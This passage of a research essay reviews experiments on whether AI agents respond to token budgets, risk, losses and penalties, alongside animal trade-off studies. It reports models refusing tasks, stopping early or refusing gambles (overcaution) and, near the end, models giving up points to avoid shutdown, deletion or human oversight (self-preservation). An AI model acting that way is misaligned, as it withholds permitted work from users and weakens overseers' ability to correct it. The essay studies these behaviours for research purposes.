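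The display did not generally make agents use fewer calls or spend less. Liu and colleagues emphasise that an agent with the display and 10 calls per tool was about as accurate on web questions as one without it and with 100, while making 40.4% fewer searches. But a limit of 10 prevents long searches whether or not the agent can see it. When both agents had 10 calls per tool, the one with the display made more calls and cost 31% more per question. Its advantage came from using more of its allowance and reading more pages.

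The customer-service results also cast doubt on scarcity as the explanation. Without the display, agents performed identically with 30 calls and with 50, so a limit of 50 can have stopped very few of them. Yet the display raised success by 4.2 points at that limit. An agent with calls to spare doesn't need to ration them, so the extra text must have helped in some other way.

That text included detailed advice as well as a balance. For web research, the prompt recommended three to five varied searches at a time while at least 70% of the budget remained, two or three between 30% and 70%, and a single focused search below 30%. Each update also ended with an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. An agent could therefore search less as its balance fell because the prompt directed it to. Some of the advice, such as starting with varied searches, might improve results even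 without a budget.

Liu and colleagues had no placebo arm. Adding one arm with the search advice but no balance, and another with the balance but no advice, would separate the effects of these parts of their prompt.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

Without a placebo, the gains on web questions could be an effect of adding any text to the prompt. They range from 1.0 to 2.6 points, which is less than the effect of one irrelevant sentence on program repair. This explanation is less convincing for software repair, where the display added 18.6 points at a limit of 50 calls.

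How the agents delivered their work may explain more of the disagreement than the kind of task, since both studies included programming. In the placebo experiment, software tested every version of the program as soon as the agent wrote it, so an agent had no deadline to miss. For software repair, Liu and colleagues used mini-SWE-agent, a program in which an agent explores a project through typed commands and normally submits its work with a separate command. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, used the same program with a limit of 120 commands. They added a count of the commands used because, without one, agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

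Ma and colleagues mention this only in passing and give no figures, but it fits the pattern in the table. Agents with a limit of 50 averaged 46 calls, so many must have reached the limit, and the display helped most at that limit. At 70 calls, the gain fell to 7.0 points. For the same reason, a student who can see the clock hands in more finished exams, without needing any view about what a minute is worth. A display also doesn't always keep agents within a limit. In *CodeClash* (2025), a programming contest between models, agents saw their turns and spending at every step, yet some models frequently used up all their turns.

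The two studies also limited different resources. An agent with seven calls left can count them, but one with 700 tokens left has to estimate how long its next reply will be, and Lin and colleagues found that models usually underestimate this. Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on rounds instead of tokens, which would test whether agents use a budget better when they can count it.

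Finally, the models differ. Nabi and colleagues used a compressed open model that ran on ordinary processors. They had planned to run the main test on real software projects with a frontier model, but had no money for it. Their second, even smaller model solved 11.1% of its tasks without a cap and none with a cap, so its results cannot show whether an announcement helps.

Company reports suggest that stronger models respond to perceived limits, though not always usefully. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition then gave the model a window of one million tokens but capped its use at 200,000, after which it worked normally again. Anthropic warns of a similar effect with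 its task budgets, which are not enforced. If the stated budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, Claude may refuse the task, do only part of it or stop early.

Neither company reports a controlled experiment, and Cognition had also added reminders to its prompts. Still, Cognition's workaround raised the model's apparent limit without letting it use that much text. This is close to changing a stated cost while keeping the real constraint fixed. If the observation is right, the lack of an effect in Qwen3-Coder does not extend to every model.

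Some developers avoid the question by having software respond to the budget, so that the agent adjusts even if the model does not. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) criticises Budget Tracker's more elaborate successor for relying on the model to regulate itself. In its own system, the model scores several possible lines of research and the software chooses among them, favouring the best more strongly as the budget shrinks. If two lines score 0.8 and 0.4, the software is twice as likely to choose the better one at the start and 16 times as likely when a quarter of the budget remains.

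### A cap is not a price

The placebo experiment measured whether agents solved more tasks, but an agent can respond to costs without solving more. It might write shorter explanations, or take more care over its first attempt because it is allowed only two, and still fix the same programs. Finding that the announcement had no effect on success therefore does not show that costs had no effect on the agents' choices.

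The agents also had few choices about how to use their tokens. They could not exchange tokens for a hint, skip a hard program to save tokens for an easier one, or keep any left over. In every arm, each token they read or wrote counted as one token against the cap. The researchers varied the size of the cap, and on the smaller set of programs success rose from 63.0% with the tight cap to 70.8% and 82.4% with the larger ones. But a larger cap lets an agent continue for longer whether or not it considers how many tokens it is using. It doesn't change how much of the budget one action uses relative to another, so the three caps are not a price schedule.

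To fill the gap, an experimenter could keep the repair task and add a purchase. Information about the hidden tests would be a natural choice, because the agents learned only how many they had passed. Suppose an agent has one token balance for a batch of faulty programs. Each attempt costs 500 tokens, and the agent can pay 250 to see an input on which its latest version fails. In pilot runs, it makes 10 attempts and buys six failing inputs, for a total of 6,500 tokens. The experimenter then makes compensated changes to the price of a failing input.

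| Charge for a failing input | Opening balance | Purchases under a fixed routine |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 5,750 | 10 attempts, 6 inputs |
| 250 | 6,500 | 10 attempts, 6 inputs |
| 500 | 8,000 | 10 attempts, 6 inputs |

As in the earlier design with searches, the agent would learn the charges only from practice purchases and its balance. The experimenter would test each of the three charges with no added sentence, with several placebo sentences, and with an announcement that the balance is limited and every purchase reduces it. The announcement is true at every charge, so its wording can stay the same.

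The relevant result is whether the agent buys fewer failing inputs as the charge rises, and whether any reduction depends on the added sentence. The number of programs it repairs would be a separate result, because an agent that replaces expensive inputs with extra attempts might repair exactly as many as before.

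## How do models respond to possible losses?

In the designs so far, an action costs the same every time an agent takes it, but real work is less predictable. For example, an agent might spend 100 tokens on a shortcut that has an even chance of saving 250 tokens later and otherwise saves nothing. The agent would end up either 150 tokens ahead or 100 behind.

The shortcut gains 25 tokens on average, but an agent could still turn it down because of risk aversion or loss aversion. Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. Loss aversion, which researchers looked for in capuchins, means giving losses more weight than equal gains.

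### The weight of a loss

Economists write the weight of a loss as λ (lambda). In the simplest formula, a gain of *x* is worth *x* and a loss of *x* is worth −λ*x*. The value of the shortcut is then:

½ × 150 − ½ × λ × 100 = 75 − 50λ

An agent with a λ of 1 values the shortcut at 25 and takes it, while an agent with a λ of 2 values it at −25 and refuses. The shortcut's value is zero at a λ of 1.5, so a refusal suggests a λ above 1.5 if nothing else explains it.

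Often, something other than loss aversion could explain why an agent refuses a gamble. An agent with exactly 100 tokens left may refuse to risk them because losing them would end its work, while an agent with 10,000 left has no such reason. The experimenter should therefore offer the gamble when the agent has plenty of tokens left, and also offer gambles that cannot lose. Given a choice between 9 tokens for certain and an even chance of 20 or nothing, an agent that takes the 9 is risk averse. An agent that is loss averse but not risk averse takes the gamble, because it pays 10 tokens on average and involves no loss for λ, the extra weight given to losses, to multiply.

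*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the fuller formula from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. The formula also raises each amount to a power, about 0.88 for people, so each further unit counts for slightly less. The classic estimate of λ for people is 2.25.

### Gambles that cannot lose

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is the broadest recent study of models' attitudes to risk, but its gambles involved no losses. Models chose between an even chance of 20 points or none and a sure amount between 5 and 15 points. (The points are called tokens in the paper, but they are unrelated to text tokens.) The sure amount at which a model switches between the two options gives its certainty equivalent, the amount it values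 as much as the gamble.

The gamble yields 10 points on average. A model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 points and takes the sure amount when it is 10 gets an estimate of 9.5, the midpoint, so 9.5 counts as neutral. The estimates for OpenAI's full-size models rose towards 9.5 over time, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

The researchers also reworded the question in 68 ways. Some versions only rephrased the odds, and others added a sentence that should not matter, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer. Claude Opus 5 has the highest number in every column of their stability table, where a higher number means that the certainty equivalent varied more. For example, swapping the order of the options moved its certainty equivalent by 0.95 points but did not move those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. By the paper's own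 definitions, Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although the accompanying text calls it "substantially more stable" than the others.

Nine models then faced the same choice on behalf of themselves, another AI system and a person. The table shows the five that clearly distinguished between these beneficiaries and one that did not.

| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a person |
|---|---|---|---|
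| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing for a person. This caution may reflect an estimate of what people want, since the prompt asked the model to judge the person's preferences and most people are risk averse. It is therefore weak evidence about the model's own attitude to risk.

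### Points that are said to matter

Mikaelson and colleagues then explained what the points would determine. For an AI system, more points meant either more GPU cores, the processors that run models, or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each point was worth $10. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences, although one of them, Qwen3-8B, chose too erratically to give valid estimates for cores or steering. Of the 20 shifts that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, 18 were towards the sure amount.

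The models responded to different stakes. Gemini did not respond to cores or steering, but its certainty equivalent fell by 0.67 points when a person stood to receive money. Opus 5 became more cautious with both cores and steering, whether they went to itself or to another AI, but hardly changed when money went to a person. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of these.

Some of these shifts could come from the extra text. In the stability tests, sentences meant to be irrelevant moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by up to 0.91 points, even after the researchers set aside the most variable fifth of the versions. The shift was close to zero for Gemini, so its response to money is better evidence that the content mattered. The prompts also gave no exchange rate for cores or steering. A model could reasonably assume that the first few extra cores help most, and so prefer a guaranteed few over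 a gamble on more, even if it doesn't particularly dislike risk.

Two limits matter more for a study of costs. First, the prompts described cores, steering and money, but nobody delivered them, so these results, like those from stated supermarket prices, only show how models respond to descriptions. Second, the worst result of any point gamble was zero. A model might see zero as a loss if it treated the sure amount as already its own, but the experiments didn't test for that. The models' caution is therefore evidence of risk aversion, but the experiments don't measure λ.

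The newest Claude model in the study, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In at least some conditions, it refused every gamble over its own points. On a question about how much autonomy it should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A token experiment should count refusals as a separate result, because dropping them could remove most of the data from one condition and little from another.

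### Is a calculation a preference?

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they work out each option's average payoff and choose the larger, which gives the same answer however the question is phrased. In support, they found that older OpenAI models came closer to neutral when the prompt asked for reasoning or listed all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

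Most older models could already calculate the averages. In the 13,538 replies where a model chose the option with the lower average, most models stated an average at least 93% of the time, and the figure was rarely wrong. Older models more often calculated the average but chose based on the story instead. Among replies that did follow the average, the share that ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These replies suggest that newer models differ from older ones more in how they use the average than in their ability to calculate it, although written reasoning may not reveal the real cause of a choice.

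Any single clear rule can produce stable choices. In some scenarios, a low result had a drastic stated effect, such as the closure of a bridge. Models chose cautiously in these scenarios, and rewording hardly changed their choices. The same models behaved differently with money. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the average payoff was $10 but gave up about 8% of it for certainty when it was $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% at the lower amount and 24% at the higher one.

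A model that always picks the option with the larger average may prefer more points even if it calculates its answer, because revealed preference does not depend on how a subject reaches its choice. A shopper who compares prices with a calculator still prefers to pay less. But a prompt that gives two amounts and a probability and requests an answer looks like a school exercise. A model may do the sum because of that format, and then behave quite differently with tokens it needs for its work.

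An experiment could check this by giving the tokens a use. Suppose an agent needs 9,000 tokens to finish a report, and can take either 9,000 for certain or an even chance of 20,000 or none. The gamble averages 10,000 tokens but finishes the report only half the time, so an agent that wants to finish should take the sure amount. If the report needs 15,000 tokens, the same agent should gamble, because 9,000 would be useless. Only an agent that switches in this way is choosing tokens for what they can do. One that gambles in both cases is maximising a number in the prompt, and one that never gambles has a habit of caution.

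### Choices before any reasoning

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between two investment portfolios without first writing out any calculations. The prompt described each portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) and ended with "I choose Option", so the next token, A or B, was the choice. For seven open models, they read the internal scores that set the probability of each letter. For five commercial models, they sampled many answers.

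They fitted the choices to this formula, where *μ* is the expected return, *σ* the standard deviation and *β* the strength of risk aversion:

value = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²)

All 12 models had a positive *β*, from about 0.003 to 0.011, and that difference is large enough to change decisions. For example, a model might choose between a portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with 12% and 30%. A model with a *β* of 0.003 values them at 5.6 and 8.9 and picks the riskier one, while a model with a *β* of 0.011 values them at 4.5 and 0.5 and picks the safer one.

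An estimate like this means little if the choices contradict each other, so Buchanan and Foster first ran six consistency tests, in which a score of 1 means perfect consistency.

| Test | What the model has to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Split its choices evenly between identical portfolios | 0 to 0.836 |
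| Monotonicity | Favour a higher return with lower risk | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | Favour A over C if it favours A over B and B over C | 0.857 to 1 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a bad portfolio gradually becomes a good one | 1 for all |
| Independence | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models ranked portfolios well, but the layout strongly influenced their choices. If a model chooses A 90% of the time when both portfolios are the same, its reflexivity score is 1 − (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2, and several models scored close to zero. The independence test measures how much adding a useless third option changes the odds of choosing one portfolio over another. If the odds go from three to one to even, the model scores 0.5. Gemma 4's average of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change. The researchers showed each pair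 in both orders and averaged the results to keep the preference for one letter out of their estimates of *β*.

"Innate" here means before reasoning, since training had already shaped every model. Buchanan and Foster showed how far training can shape a model by training a small Llama model towards a *β* of 0.0045. On new portfolios, the *β* estimated from the model's choices was 0.00456.

The risk aversion of every model in the portfolio study seems to conflict with the near-neutral choices in the point gambles. The two studies tested different models, and most of those in the portfolio study are older. Reasoning may matter too. But ability to calculate cannot fully explain the difference, because the portfolio prompt gave the expected return, and a model choosing only by average return could have picked the larger number. The investment setting may have contributed, since even GPT-5.6 Sol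 and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly risk averse when Mikaelson and colleagues asked them to manage a pension fund. The portfolio prompt never mentioned a loss, so it cannot separate risk aversion from loss aversion either.

### Measuring λ directly

Estimating λ requires gambles that mix gains with losses. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offered models a coin toss that wins $6 or loses an amount that rises in $1 steps. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, its λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and the researchers take the midpoint, 1.35. GPT-4o averaged 1.09, so it gave losses about 9% more weight than gains.

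Other models also have a λ close to 1, meaning they weigh losses and gains about equally. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models choices between gambles and sure amounts of up to £12, and estimated λ values from 0.88 to 1.59. Five of the models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a λ of about 1 for Qwen3 models that reason before answering.

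Most of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested took the sure amount when the gamble had the same average payoff. Many models would therefore refuse an even chance to win or lose £5 when the alternative was a sure £0. An experimenter who offered only that gamble might blame loss aversion when the models were only choosing certainty to break a tie, so the size of the loss has to vary to tell the two apart.

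Asking models how a loss would feel can't replace observing their choices. When the models rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than losses of the same size, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway down. Two models also rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, and the bias towards gains disappeared in one and slightly reversed in the other. Neither set of ratings reliably predicted the models' choices.

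A few sentences about research can also make a model loss averse. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o the abstract of a review that put average human loss aversion (λ) at 1.96, and told it to answer using only that information. Its λ rose from 1.09 to 1.79, even though the abstract presented loss aversion as a bias. Its λ was 1.04 when the text came from a later paper that found almost no loss aversion in people. In another test, a made-up experiment on 43 people influenced the models about as much as one on 10,583. Because the model was told to rely on the text, this partly tests whether it follows instructions, but it also shows how easily a prompt that mentions loss aversion could produce it.

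The later paper also casts doubt on the human benchmark. It reanalysed the review's data and found an average λ of 1.07 for gambles that had equal gains and losses and did not appear in a fixed order. If that figure is right, models with a λ near 1 are not so different from people.

### Saved or lost

Many experiments on losses change only how the outcomes are described. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 older models Kahneman and Tversky's best-known pair of such questions. In one version, people receive 1,000 and choose between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more. In the other, they receive 2,000 and choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. The possible final amounts are the same, yet most people take the sure option in the first version and gamble in the second.

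Like the capuchins' choices, this pattern shows reference dependence, but it does not measure λ. With the human exponent of 0.88, a sure 500 has a value of about 237 and a 50% chance of 1,000 has a value of about 218, so the sure amount is better among gains. Among losses, the values are −237λ and −218λ, so the gamble is better whatever λ is. Ge and colleagues left λ out of their main analysis for a related reason. When every outcome is a loss, a higher λ can't be distinguished from more decisive choosing.

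Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found very large effects of this kind. Each scenario put 600 units at risk, such as people or thousands of dollars. In one version of each scenario the safe option saved 200, and in the other it lost 400, which is the same outcome. The risky option saved all or none. In some runs the model could first read two to four cards with more details. The table gives the percentage of safe choices without cards, and the gap between the two wordings in percentage points.

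| Model | "Saved", no cards | "Lost", no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, two cards | Gap, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Without cards, every model gambled much more when the wording mentioned losses. The cards narrowed most of these gaps, but Chandramouli and Gernand point out that most of the details on the cards counted against the risky option. The cards could therefore have led models to choose that option less often without making them less sensitive to the wording.

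All six models answered without a separate reasoning step, which may be why the effects were so large. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss wording, more so than their human participants, while models trained for mathematical reasoning were not. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B, which reasons before it answers, and found a gap of only 2 points when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt announced a framing study, the gap was 62 points with the famous disease outbreak scenario and 79 with an invented one. The model had evidently learned what result to expect from such a study. Adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical and independent-minded reversed the effect, and it gambled more when the wording mentioned gains.

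Loss wording can also change the probabilities a model gives without changing its final choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option. In one scenario Jev favoured the sure option in all 1,000 responses, but loss wording lowered the probability it gave to the gamble by an average of 10.7 points, whereas people usually become more willing to gamble under loss wording. When models give advice, wording may affect how firm the advice is more than which option it favours. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, found that restating a probability as a gain or a loss changed the type of recommendation in 32.4% of cases across seven models, mostly to or from an uncertain answer.

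### Two allowances with the same outcomes

None of these studies took anything away from a model. A version of the capuchins' two-trader test could do so with text tokens. Before each of several tasks, the agent chooses one of two allowances:

- The growing allowance opens at 1,000 tokens and has an even chance of gaining 1,000 more.
- The shrinking allowance opens at 2,000 tokens and has an even chance of losing 1,000.

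Both allowances leave the agent with either 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, with equal probability. The software applies the change and the agent then has to do the task with the tokens that remain, so the number left matters if the task is demanding enough. An agent that considers only the final balance has no reason to prefer either allowance, so a consistent preference for one would show an effect of framing.

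Preferring a growing allowance to a shrinking one would not necessarily show loss aversion. If the agent judges each change against the opening balance, the growing allowance is worth +500 on average and the shrinking one −500λ, where λ is the weight it gives losses relative to gains. It then prefers the growing allowance even when λ is 1. If it also counts the opening balance as a gain, the values are 1,500 and 2,000 − 500λ, and it prefers the growing allowance only when λ is above 1. Estimating λ itself would require mixed gambles over the same balance, with losses of several sizes.

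Because the outcomes are identical, the choice resembles the reflexivity test, in which many models simply favoured one letter. Each allowance should therefore appear equally often in each position and under each label. If a model chose at random, it would pick the growing allowance in about 45% to 55% of runs in 95% of experiments with 400 independent runs.

Timing also matters, as it did for the monkeys. The software has to add or remove tokens before the agent can spend any. Otherwise an agent with the shrinking allowance could first buy something that the growing allowance would not yet cover, so the outcomes would differ. The amounts should also be less familiar, such as 1,370 and 2,740, because 1,000 and 2,000 come from Kahneman and Tversky.

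The experimenter can run the test in three forms to distinguish a response to losing tokens from a response to the word "lose". The first uses "gain" and "lose". The second uses neutral wording, such as "The balance opens at 2,740 and settles at 1,370 or 2,740." In the third, the prompt does not describe the allowances, and the agent learns about them from practice rounds in which its balance rises, falls or stays the same.

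| What drives the choice | "Gain" and "lose" | Neutral wording | Balances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "lose" | Growing | No preference | No preference |
| Rises and falls in the balance | Growing | Growing | Growing |
| The final balance | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| The larger opening number | Shrinking | Shrinking | Shrinking |

A fourth form keeps the word "loses" but uses it equally often in both descriptions. In the description of the growing allowance, the balance stays at 1,370 if the agent loses a coin toss and rises if it wins. In the description of the shrinking one, the balance falls if the agent loses and stays at 2,740 if it wins. If the preference for the growing allowance is strong in the first form but disappears here, the word was probably responsible.

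The experimenter can then measure how strong any remaining preference is. If the experimenter adds 100 tokens to the shrinking allowance, it becomes better than the growing one by 100 tokens, whichever way the toss goes. An agent that still chooses the growing allowance gives up those tokens every time. The experimenter can raise the bonus until the agent switches, which shows how many tokens it will give up to avoid seeing its balance fall.

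## Will a model give up something it favours to avoid a cost?

To measure what an animal will give up to avoid something unpleasant, researchers attach the unpleasant thing to a resource the animal already wants, then increase it until the animal gives up the resource. They call this a motivational trade-off.

### A better shell for a stronger shock

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and almost never leave one unless another is available. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers gave the crabs electric shocks inside their shells. Some crabs were in a type of shell that hermit crabs prefer, and others were in a type they like less. The voltage rose with each shock until most of the crabs got out. On average, crabs left the less preferred shells at 14.99 volts and the preferred shells at 17.7 volts.

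If crabs fled a shock only by reflex, as a person pulls a hand off a hot stove, the quality of their shells should not affect when they leave. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* reports that the type of shell affected when crabs left their shells but not the voltage at which they first flinched, which suggests that the better shells were not just insulating them.

If *V* is the value of the shell and *c*(*s*) is the cost of a shock of *s* volts, the crab should stay while *V* is greater than *c*(*s*) and leave at the voltage where they are equal. A better shell raises *V* and therefore that voltage. A single choice can't reveal this, because nearly every crab might stay at 5 volts and leave at 25, whichever shell it had. The researchers had to vary the shock to find the switching point, and vary the shell to show that the switching point depended on the shell's value.

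Disliking something does not always mean giving up something else to avoid it. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, shore crabs received a shock of 6 or 12 volts as they entered a dark shelter. Both voltages usually made them run, but only crabs that received 12 volts came out into the light.

In another hermit crab experiment, 41% of crabs left their shells when the water smelled of a predator, compared with 80% when it had a different smell and 95% when it had none. The crabs that left did so at about the same voltage in each case, so their average voltage would not have shown the effect of the predator's smell. Because the researchers stopped at 25 volts, the crabs that stayed have no recorded switching point, much like answers cut off by a cap.

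Elwood concludes that these trade-offs are consistent with pain but do not prove it. The experiments also have two features that are useful in a test of cost-sensitivity: the crabs received real shocks, and they valued their shells without being told to.

### Points against described pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapted the test for language models. A model was told to maximise its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and it received the number of points it chose. In one version, it was told that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain". In the other, it was told that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The researchers specified the intensity of the feeling on a scale from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure. They ran each of the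 36 prompts 50 times on nine models. With no pain or pleasure in the prompt, every model chose 3 every time.

The table shows the level from which most responses gave up a point, setting aside brief reversals.

| Model | Pain, rated | Pain, in words | Pleasure, rated | Pleasure, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | Moderate | Never | Never |
| GPT-4o | 3 | Lowest level | 5 | Intense |
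| Command R+ | 6 | Very intense | 5 | Intense |
| GPT-4o mini | Lowest level | Lowest level | Lowest level | Intense |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lowest level | Lowest level | Never | Never |
| PaLM 2 | Lowest level | Lowest level | Never | Never |

Some models switched abruptly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the three points in every run when the pain was rated 2, in 30% of runs at 3, and in none at 4. But when a model switched depended on how the prompt described the pain. GPT-4o accepted pain rated 1 out of 10 in 96% of runs, but "extremely mild" pain in only 10%. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it did not rank that word as the most severe.

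The other two models are harder to classify. Claude 3 Opus avoided pain at every intensity and sometimes refused to play. It refused in 38 of 50 runs when the pain was "extremely intense" but in only 4 when it was "excruciating". Llama 3.1 8B often chose 1, which makes no sense in either game because 2 gives more points and is no worse in any other way.

### Whose goal is it?

The same prompt gave the model both the goal and the reason to abandon it. The model had no use for the points, and no pain followed the choice. The points and the pain were therefore only descriptions, like the GPU cores and money that researchers attached to gambles. The prompt also introduced the penalty with "However", which suggests that the writer expected the penalty to matter. The model could be following whichever part of the prompt seems more important to the writer.

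A model could produce these graded responses by predicting what a sensible person would do, which is to accept mild pain for a point and refuse severe pain. Keeling and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness led some models to put points first, and that training for harmlessness led others to avoid any mention of pain.

Their game also has no equivalent of the comparison between shells. The level of pain varied, but avoiding it always meant giving up one point. If the third option were worth 30 points instead of 3, a model that weighs pain against points should tolerate more pain before switching, while one that follows a rule such as "avoid pain above 2" should switch at the same level as before.

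Keeling and colleagues conclude only that some models have detailed representations of how strongly pain and pleasure motivate behaviour. They leave open whether these representations motivate the model or only help it imitate people. They also point out that inferring feelings from trade-offs in animals relies on similarities in bodies and nervous systems that models lack. They think the results make sentience in models worth investigating, but do not make these models serious candidates for it.

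In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) repeated the game with Gemma 2 9B. Gemma avoided the painful option almost every time, but the researchers could still read the intensity of the pain from its internal activity. The model evidently represented the size of the penalty without adjusting its choice to it.

They also found an internal direction that separated pain from pleasure. Adding activity along this direction shifted the model's preference between 2 and 3, so the direction influences the choice, but this doesn't show what the direction represents. Simple word counts from the prompt also carried much of the information about pain and pleasure, so the model could be responding to vocabulary.

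### Shutdown, deletion and free time

Pain may be an odd penalty for a language model. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the game but replaced pain with penalties specific to AI systems. In five versions, the penalty for choosing 3 was less GPU power, restricted capabilities, a shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. In a sixth, the reward for choosing 2 was free time. They tested eight models at 11 levels of penalty or reward, from 0 to 10, with 50 runs at each level.

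A combination of one model and one consequence counted as a coherent trade-off if it met three criteria:

- A logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the choices, had to find an effect of the level with a p-value below 0.05.
- The average choice at levels 0 to 5 had to differ enough from the average at levels 6 to 10. The researchers divided the difference by the typical spread between levels, a measure called Cohen's *d*, and required more than 0.5.
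- The choices had to move in one direction only, either gradually or with a sharp switch.

A gradual change with a *d* above 0.8 counted as "adaptive", and other qualifying changes counted as "threshold-based". Only five of the 48 combinations (10.4%) fell into either category. Another 17 showed a weaker effect, and 26 showed none. The paper's introduction gives 8.3% instead of 10.4%, but that is the share of threshold-based cases alone.

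| Model | Consequence | Type | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Restricted capabilities | Adaptive | 3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deletion | Threshold | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Deletion | Threshold | 2.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Deletion | Threshold | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | Less GPU power | Threshold | 1.35 |

The third criterion is too strict, because a model can fail it by chance. Suppose a model's true rate of taking the points falls by exactly 10 percentage points at each level, from 100% to 0%. With 50 runs per level, chance alone would make the observed rate rise at some level more than half the time, and the model would fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have failed in this way in the restricted-capabilities condition. Its *d* was 3.56, and its choices ranged from always taking the points to never taking them, but they did not move in one direction throughout, so the result counted as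 weak.

The criteria are too lenient in another respect. Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points when the chance of deletion was zero but never at any higher level tested, which is a veto. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points up to level 4 and stopped at level 5, which looks more like an exchange.

Level 0 is a useful control because the prompt still mentions the penalty but sets it to nothing. GPT-4o's fitted curve for shutdown implies that it would take the three points only about 10% of the time at level 0, even though taking them would not lead to shutdown. Most of its reluctance must therefore have come from the topic or the wording rather than the size of the penalty.

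The one adaptive result is also hard to interpret, because the prompt about restricted capabilities defined its scale in terms of shutdowns, from "no shutdown time" to "the longest shutdown imaginable". Gemini's smooth response could have been to the restriction, to the shutdown, or just to the rising number.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid shutdown or deletion only to keep earning points in later rounds, by adding a sentence saying that this was the final round. Gemini's choices barely changed, and GPT-4o became more averse to oversight. With GPT-5, the effect of restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial support for this explanation. But the estimated effect only shrank from −0.20 to −0.16, and the final-round test had a fifth as many runs, so the smaller sample may explain the loss of significance.

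### Four rooms of letters

In these games, the researchers assigned the goal. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, first looked for something each model seemed to favour. They invited three Claude models to talk about anything, 300 times each, and picked out recurring topics. Opus 4 often wrote about consciousness, understanding and "liminal spaces".

They then built a virtual environment of four rooms with 20 letters each. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After a tour with previews of the letters, the model could move between rooms, read a letter, or wait. It automatically answered every letter it read. Sessions lasted 20 minutes, or 10 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which tended to stop exploring early.

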